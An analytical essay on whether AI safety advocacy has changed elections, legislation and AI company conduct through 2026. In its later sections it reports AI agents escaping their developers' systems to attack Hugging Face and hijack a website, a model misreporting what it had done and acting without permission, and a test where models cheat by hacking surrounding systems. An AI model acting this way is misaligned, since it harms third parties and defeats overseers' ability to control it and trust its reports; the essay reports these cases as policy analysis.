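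Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats were boosters. The article does not give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept similar seats. If most Republicans in marginal districts were boosters, a swing to the Democrats would produce the same figure even if AI had no effect on the vote. One of the 13, Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, may have been among the AI safety movement's better Republican contacts. The Center for AI Policy had once endorsed him for promising to prioritise AI safety, and he later pressed AI chief executives about their security commitments.

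In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more voters named government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, and they consider it unclear how much AI affected the results. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, nearly twice the total for all AI super PACs. Much of that advertising was about electricity bills and favours for rich companies, so voters' concerns about data centres may be hard to separate from their concerns about the cost of living and corruption.

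The national swing probably decided most of these races, with data centres probably giving Democrats a useful way to talk about prices and corruption. AI super PACs probably changed few results either way. That fits Broockman and Kalla's finding about general elections, where most people vote by party. Spending can have more influence in primaries, because every candidate belongs to the same party, but the Bores race shows that a group can spend heavily in a primary and still lose.

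Super PAC spending can influence legislators as well as elections. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores may hesitate to sponsor the next AI bill, and there will be no record of a bill that was never introduced. White thinks crypto's power rested largely on this kind of fear, and that its losses have weakened it. The same may now be true of AI money.

The value of election spending also depends on timing. Members elected in November 2026 take office in January 2027, and the next House election is in November 2028. An advocate who thinks decisions about AI may become irreversible before then has little reason to save money for that election, and much more reason to lobby the Congress that takes office in 2027.

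### Which allies, and at what price?

In 2023, AI safety advocates could work largely outside party politics. Scientists and company heads signed statements together, Britain held a summit, and President Biden issued an executive order. Anton Leicht, the writer who is wary of a mass movement, thinks that approach is over. His view is plausible because a new president has rescinded the order, super PACs have made AI an election issue, and companies' goodwill is much less dependable when rules might cost them money.

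Advocates could join forces with people who are angry about jobs, electricity bills or data centres. A reader of Segerie's essay argues that public hostility to data centres is close to the best situation advocates could hope for, because creating a negative view of AI is the hard part and capable politicians can direct it towards better policies. Bores campaigned against "tech oligarchs" but proposed policies on transparency and accountability. The same reader thinks advocates should stop telling people that they are worried about the wrong things. Someone concerned about racist AI could learn that developers cannot reliably control what their models do, which is also central to the safety argument.

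Advocates who help to elect candidates critical of the AI industry still have to lobby them after they win. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects victory speeches from the midterms, including Sherrod Brown's declaration in Ohio that "I do not work for data centers." Brown can honour that statement without ever voting for frontier model testing.

Partisanship is a more serious drawback, because an alliance built around data centres would tie AI safety, on which the parties still roughly agree, to the AI issue on which they disagree most. On Newsweek's scale, where 1 is most sceptical of AI and 5 is most favourable, the parties' average positions were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The members of Congress who had discussed AGI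 or loss of control by mid-2026 were also fairly evenly divided, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats on one count.

President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers. A federal AI law therefore needs either his signature or many Republican votes, even though Democrats may now seem the obvious partners. Public First's backing of Republicans looked wasteful on election night, when most of those in close races lost, but it makes more sense as a way to keep access to the party, provided the Republicans it helps go on to support safety rules.

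Its connection with Anthropic also gives legislators good reason to be suspicious, because one AI company's allies are asking for rules that would bind its rivals. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes White as saying that the contest between the super PACs "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic may still sincerely want regulation, and its money has helped candidates who want it too. Segerie has met this suspicion in Europe. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with alarming hacking skills, officials asked him whether it was "just hype", and he had to assure them that the underlying trend was real, whatever they thought of the company's marketing.

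He wants more advocates who are independent of American AI companies, and thinks they should name the risks openly. About ten organisations once invited CeSIA to sign a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had backed a public call for limits on AI, yet the text named no specific risk because its drafters feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined and sent its own submission. The drafters' caution was reasonable for a first approach, but officials are unlikely to learn about loss of control from people who avoid mentioning it. Independent advocates also need funding. Few donors outside the industry can match what Public First spent on Bores alone, and the Center for AI Policy, which was frank about catastrophic risk, closed for lack of money.

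## Has advocacy caused governments to act?

Governments have done a lot about AI since 2023, and advocates claim some of the credit. Four questions help to judge such a claim. Did the action follow the pressure soon enough to be a response to it? Did officials cite the campaign or repeat its arguments? Would they have acted anyway? Did the action last?

We can rarely be certain whether advocacy caused a government to act. Officials may quote experts to justify something they already wanted, or not mention a group that helped write the text. We can only guess what would have happened without the campaign, but we can guess better if we know what officials were doing beforehand and who else wanted the same thing. Whether a measure lasted is weak evidence about what caused it, but a measure that ends before dangerous AI arrives does not reduce the risk.

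### Letters, a summit and an executive order

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter also asked governments to force a pause if the companies would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The statement made no specific demand, and it had much more success with governments.

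Within days Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking very carefully at the statement, and on 7 June he announced a summit on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement in her annual address that September, and Sunak quoted it in a speech in October. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

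There is good evidence that the British government would not have acted as it did without advocacy. In late March 2023 it published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach, proposed no new AI law and gave extreme risks little space. By June it had put Ian Hogarth in charge of a new taskforce on frontier models. Hogarth, an investor, had just written a newspaper essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". ChatGPT had made some response likely, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead on technology, but neither explains why the summit was about catastrophic risk rather than, say, jobs or copyright.

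President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 is harder to credit to the same people. His officials had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" a year earlier, before ChatGPT was released. The order also covered privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to jobs, which had their own campaigners. The part closest to AI safety advocates' demands required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. Biden would probably have issued some kind of order without the letters, but it might not have included those requirements.

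President Trump revoked the US executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Three weeks after the revocation, France hosted the second summit after Bletchley, which it had renamed from the "AI Safety Summit" to the "AI Action Summit". Vice President JD Vance told the audience there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests several reasons for the change, including new governments, other urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition, none of which advocates controlled.

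The organisations created in 2023 have survived better than the rules. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and still tests frontier models. Its American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026, Trump signed an order that partly revived Biden's safety testing, 17 months after he abolished it, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Some of the staff who knew how to carry out that testing had remained.

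### California and New York

State legislation gives the clearest evidence that advocates have caused governments to act. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which means proposing it to a legislator and helping to draft and promote it. Three groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, sponsored SB-1047, a bill about AI catastrophes that a state senator introduced in February 2024. The senator probably would not have introduced it without such groups.

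California's SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its first version would have created a state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general sue negligent developers before any harm occurred. In August 2024 its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, dropped both provisions, partly to satisfy Anthropic, which then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

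Newsom also asked a group of academics what to do instead. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, and Wiener rebuilt SB-53 around it. This time the bill made companies disclose their safety practices but did not make them liable for catastrophes. His July version still required outside audits starting in 2030, but he dropped them before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

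New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest provisions after the legislature had passed it. The version passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion of damage. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, whose office proposed replacing most of the text with that of California's law. She signed the bill in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban, but the sponsors kept a faster reporting deadline than California's and gained a new state office to oversee the law, which takes effect in January 2027.

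| Provision | SB-1047, passed August 2024, vetoed | SB-53, signed September 2025 | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, governor's version, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

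SB-53's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million fine is small. The largest companies had begun to publish safety frameworks before SB-53 passed, so the law partly required what they were already doing, though it does make it harder for them to stop. Advocates needed almost two years from the introduction of SB-1047 to get a disclosure law into force, in a state where one party controls the government and many of the experts live.

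### The fight over preemption

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI laws. This was an attempt at preemption, which means that a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

The margin exaggerates how strongly senators felt. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the Senate push for the moratorium, had negotiated a five-year version with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn. She withdrew her support the night before the vote, and once the provision was clearly going to fail, Cruz and nearly everyone else voted to remove it. Blackburn said that states must be able to protect their citizens until Congress passed laws on matters such as children's online safety. Musicians in her state, Tennessee, had won a state law against AI copies of their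 voices. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected to the moratorium. AI safety groups were a useful part of this coalition, but they would almost certainly have lost without the others.

The victory has needed repeated defence. House leaders tried and failed to put preemption into the annual defence bill late in 2025. On 11 December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order cannot override a state law. His administration then proposed that Congress override such laws. The plan would also rule out new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

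In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. Their 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of the leading companies twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

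On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports, which were still meant to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations". By December Trahan had revised the bill so that stronger state laws would stand, and Obernolte no longer formally supported it.

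State laws have lasted so far. Congress's proposals have improved from a ten-year ban on enforcing them, with nothing in return, to bills that leave the states alone. Advocates can reasonably claim some credit for this, though in this case they were defending the status quo.

### Autumn 2026, day by day

Over the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. In the worst case, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's systems and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins that began during tests. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thought it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the alarm "another Covid hoax".

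Congress had done almost nothing about AI safety concerns by 4 September. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found no committee preparing a hearing, although 20 representatives had asked Speaker Mike Johnson for one. The Senate was in recess until 14 September. House leaders had come back briefly to pass a funding bill, then cancelled two weeks of sessions so members could campaign. Also on 4 September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board, and that company officials had known for weeks.

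On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon warned in a post that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone before 2030. He had just quit his job as a researcher at Anthropic after four months and given up his shares. Current staff publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger wrote that they really did believe AI could kill all humans, and Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen in the next few years. The next day Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative, called for a special session of Congress on AI.

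Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had demanded urgent action by Friday 11 September. They had little agreement on what to do. Ted Lieu wanted a compulsory "kill switch", Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually lose their credibility.

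The people who could have scheduled a vote showed much less urgency. Johnson planned to bring a bill about data centres to the floor, but he gave no sign of wanting a wider AI law and spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies. The House had only four working days left before the election. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) reports that Trump largely dismissed the concerns and said that the United States must not fall behind China. Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) describes Senate negotiations that OpenAI supported. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the negotiations would leave the industry to police itself.

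On 16 September ten members of the House, three of them Republicans, wrote to their leaders asking for legislation "before true catastrophes occur". Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, had counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor, and the House then left for six weeks.

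The White House acted instead. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is only the administration's name for all AI. An order signed the same day told federal agencies to use the term, but Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that it left the legal definitions unchanged.

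Companies that sign the Accord agree to monitor what their frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The monitoring should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A separate internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the Accord creates no legal duties, although its text allows that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. The Accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

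Trump called the companies' voluntary commitment "morally binding" and praised their "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". Amodei's reading fits the text better, since the commitment has no dates or penalties and companies could do little and still comply.

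Before setting deadlines, the administration's AI task force had to reconcile what Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the White House announced that by the end of the year each company would form its internal team, hire its auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance (White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

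### What caused the Accord?

Coxon's post came three weeks before the Accord, early enough to have influenced it. The evidence that it affected Congress is fairly convincing. By 4 September, most of the break-ins had been public for weeks and Congress was quiet. A week later, dozens of members were calling for action. The end of the recess doesn't explain the change, because the Senate was still away and the House was not due back until the following week. Other alarming news had come out in the meantime, including the German website and another incident at Anthropic. But Luna and others responded within a day or two of Coxon's post, and the panic Solender describes was about the insiders' warnings.

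The clearest official response to Coxon himself came from New York City. City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October about a package of AI bills. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned that it could subpoena them, and the Council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). One bill would give whistleblowers a share of the fines their reports lead to. A city council has little power over frontier AI, but it arranged a public hearing with the companies in less than a month.

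It is much less clear that Coxon or any campaign caused the Accord. The break-ins could obviously have caused it instead. The Accord specifically calls for companies to stop their models from hacking, and Basu describes it as Washington's response to the safety failures. In their letter of 16 September, the House members also blamed "recent incidents", although U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) also mentions the insiders' warnings. If Coxon had stayed in his job, the White House would still have had to respond to AI agents attacking American companies. But the incidents alone had not moved Congress much, and insiders probably made them harder to ignore by saying publicly what they thought the incidents meant.

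National security officials had been pushing for more control well before the summer. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for new models, largely because Anthropic's Mythos was so good at finding security flaws. The export-control order against Anthropic followed in June. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and its December meeting with the companies also covered new discoveries in codebreaking. This is strong evidence that the administration would have acted on frontier AI in 2026 without any campaign.

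Trump signed five weeks before the election, when polls showed that most voters thought AI was moving too fast. A signing ceremony let him look active without passing a law. But if votes had been the only motive, the task force would have had little reason to set deadlines a month after polling day. It may have expected the new Democratic majorities to hold hearings and wanted something to show them.

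The companies' own wishes probably best explain the Accord's form. Six rivals signed a document that required little of them, was not binding and might reduce the demand for a law. Some wanted more, as Amodei did, but none had an obvious reason to refuse. The four layers also resemble practice in finance. Banks have long combined internal controls, separate checks, audits and board oversight, and Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial markets regulator. Advocates had been asking for outside audits of AI companies since SB-1047, so the idea may have come from them or from finance.

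Some federal action in 2026 was likely even without advocacy, and the break-ins and security concerns are the best explanation for it. Advocacy, including the warnings from insiders, probably made the action happen sooner and made doing nothing politically harder, but it did not secure a binding rule. No one can judge whether the Accord will last until the first deadlines have passed.

### Bills before Congress and a British compact

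The bills in Congress became stronger in the two months after a voluntary accord, even though the accord might have reduced the pressure on Congress to legislate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in *Transformer*, compares three bills that were before Congress on 4 December. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

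| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main powers | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Lori Trahan (D) |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | Adam Schiff (D) |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government sets safety standards, can block release and can limit how fast capabilities grow | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |

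The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what advocates worried about loss of control have asked for. It would let CAISI limit capability growth and require human oversight of AI research, so CAISI could in effect forbid a company to automate that research completely. Developers would also be liable when their models did unintended things to others, as the agents did to Hugging Face.

It is too early to judge whether any of this will last, but the other parts of the test give advocates some encouragement. The revised text came after the pressure, and it addresses risks that few members of Congress had discussed in public two years earlier. Hashim and colleagues see a change from vague calls for action to "concrete bill text". However, not all of the bills started with Coxon. Trahan's first version predates his resignation by more than six weeks, and she could revise it quickly because it already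 existed.

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is the delay before most of it takes effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If METR's current doubling time of about 129 days held, the length of task that the best models can complete would grow about nineteenfold in those 18 months. Even if the new Congress passed the bill and Trump signed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

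Britain is again trying to lead an international effort on AI. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

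Burnham's language is close to that of ControlAI, which had already won over many British parliamentarians. That suggests some influence, though the summer's break-ins would have given any prime minister reason to talk about control. His priorities also differ from the campaigners'. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The timing of any British law therefore depends partly on other governments, including the American one, which, like Britain, declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in 2025.

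## Do AI companies change their conduct under pressure?

Advocates who find governments too slow can press AI companies directly. A handful of firms train the most capable models, and their chief executives can change how they do it without winning a vote or waiting for a standards committee. Judged only by speed, companies are the best target advocates have. For example, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, though no law required it to.

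Competition discourages AI companies from slowing down. A company that holds back a model loses customers and some of its lead, while everyone shares the benefit, which may vanish if a rival releases something similar. If every company reasons this way, they will all go faster than any of them would like. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus in the industry that progress may soon demand a slowdown, but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". If so, we should expect companies to give way fairly readily to demands that are easy to meet, but to resist or backslide on demands that threaten their competitive position.

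### Do companies keep their promises?

The most careful check covers the eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

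The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

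These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company might guard its model weights well but disclose little about it for good security reasons. Other scores are too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people to recognise AI-generated audio and images, but many of them don't make models that produce either. All 16 described what their models can do, which companies already have a commercial reason to do. The study also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

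The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, has a panel of experts grade companies on a wider range of safety practices. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers also found that these three companies and Meta, the top four in the ranking, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds.

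The grades combine technical testing with governance and transparency. They do not certify how safely any particular model behaves, as eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reported a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practice.

SaferAI's 2025 ratings are harsher. Anthropic scored highest at 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher in October 2024. If low ratings embarrassed companies into improving, their scores should rise between rounds, though the assessors may have become stricter.

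### Two campaigns with specific demands

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, without a model card. A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for significant new models. After complaints from researchers and journalists, it published a six-page card about three weeks after the release and gave more detail on its safety testing at the end of April.

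PauseAI then protested against the delay outside Google DeepMind's London offices in June, and in August it published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians. The letter asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to dates for publishing its safety evaluations, and to name the outside organisations that test its models. Google replied that it was already meeting its commitments.

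Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, did come with a model card and a separate report on severe risks. That was roughly what PauseAI had wanted, but Google had other reasons to publish promptly. It had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI over the summer, and California's disclosure law, SB-53, was about to take effect. The protest also can't explain the spring documents, which came out before it. The campaign may have helped make late publication embarrassing, but the new rules better explain the change.

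Other companies' publications fit this pattern. In May, OpenAI (2026) presented its Frontier Governance Framework as an account of how its practices align with California's law and the European code. Advocates who spent two years on a disclosure law may therefore have done more to change what companies publish than those who protested one missing report.

The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring more plausibly caused a change. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later set up a company to raise money and kept control of it. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. Opponents included California charities, former employees and AI safety groups, and Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI. In April 2025 more than 30 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and several former OpenAI staff, published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in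 charge.

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Companies rarely say so plainly that outsiders changed their minds. In October, the attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead on conditions that included a safety committee, under the nonprofit, with the power to halt a model's release.

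Even so, the attorneys general were already looking into the plan before the letter appeared, and might have objected anyway. The campaigners probably helped most by giving them legal arguments and evidence from former employees. They also didn't get everything they wanted. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so critics doubt the nonprofit will ever overrule it.

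The two campaigns differed mainly in what the company risked by refusing. Google risked some bad publicity. OpenAI had good reason to compromise because the attorneys general could block a deal on which billions of dollars of investment depended.

### How safety frameworks have changed

Companies now publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities and say what they will do when a model reaches them, an idea that came from outside the industry. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced it in 2023 and the first company piloted such a policy that September. Twelve developers have now published one. Governments helped the idea spread. Before the Bletchley summit, Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and LCFI's *AI Safety Policies*, an assessment by a research centre at Cambridge, marked Google DeepMind down because it had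 no policy on capability thresholds ready. Google DeepMind published one the following May, days before the next summit.

Within about two years, most of the leading AI companies had adopted a nonprofit's proposal for safety frameworks, without a law requiring it. This is one of advocacy's better results, but the companies can rewrite the frameworks at any time, and some changes have weakened them.

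| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Publishes the first framework, with a commitment to pause if safeguards fall behind | Tighter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allows itself to relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its commitment to pause | Looser |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI | Expands monitoring and requires models to pass an alignment test before staff can use them | Tighter |

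Anthropic's change matters most because its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the model for the others. The original policy divided models into safety levels. If Anthropic's models outgrew its ability to meet the next level's safety requirements, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and provisions for outside review of those reports. It also has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

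Anthropic was fairly open about its reasons. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive asked what sense it made to bind Anthropic alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost quotes a company statement that blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. There is a reasonable case for the change. If the most careful company stops and the others carry on, companies that take fewer precautions will lead AI development. Outsiders may also learn more from regular risk reports than from a threshold that the company itself interprets.

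But a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. Anthropic had benefited from the old promise, since people who might have distrusted the company took it as a reason to work there or support it. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online post defending the change, recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees described the policy as a binding commitment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is also critical, but credits the company with abandoning the promise openly instead of quietly breaking it later. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four times in five months, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and outsiders can hardly hold a company to a text that changes so often.

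In the summer OpenAI moved the other way, for reasons that had little to do with its earlier promises. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, a large enough expense that it is probably not just for show. Anthropic argued that same week that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

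The evidence on OpenAI is still mixed. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI's training pause was also short. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back some large training runs for longer than the initial two weeks, but restarted the main one on 28 August. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced a delay.

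### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But its safety had got worse in two respects, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

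Leading AI companies rarely abandon a finished model over safety, and the timing of OpenAI's decision to do so suggests outside pressure. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and issued a public warning less than three weeks earlier, and OpenAI signed the White House Accord the next day. Sam Altman had also joined calls that month for a slower pace, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Releasing a model that his own staff considered less safe would have looked hypocritical. But no campaign had asked OpenAI to withhold this model, and outsiders did not know how it had done in internal tests. Outside pressure could have made a bad release more damaging to OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why the company had safety concerns about this model.

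OpenAI's own tests explain that better. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built a test in which a model facing very hard or impossible tasks could cheat by breaking into the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a new alignment test that can block a model even from internal use. By late September, OpenAI had stricter standards and a recent model that met them, and GPT-6.1 compared badly.

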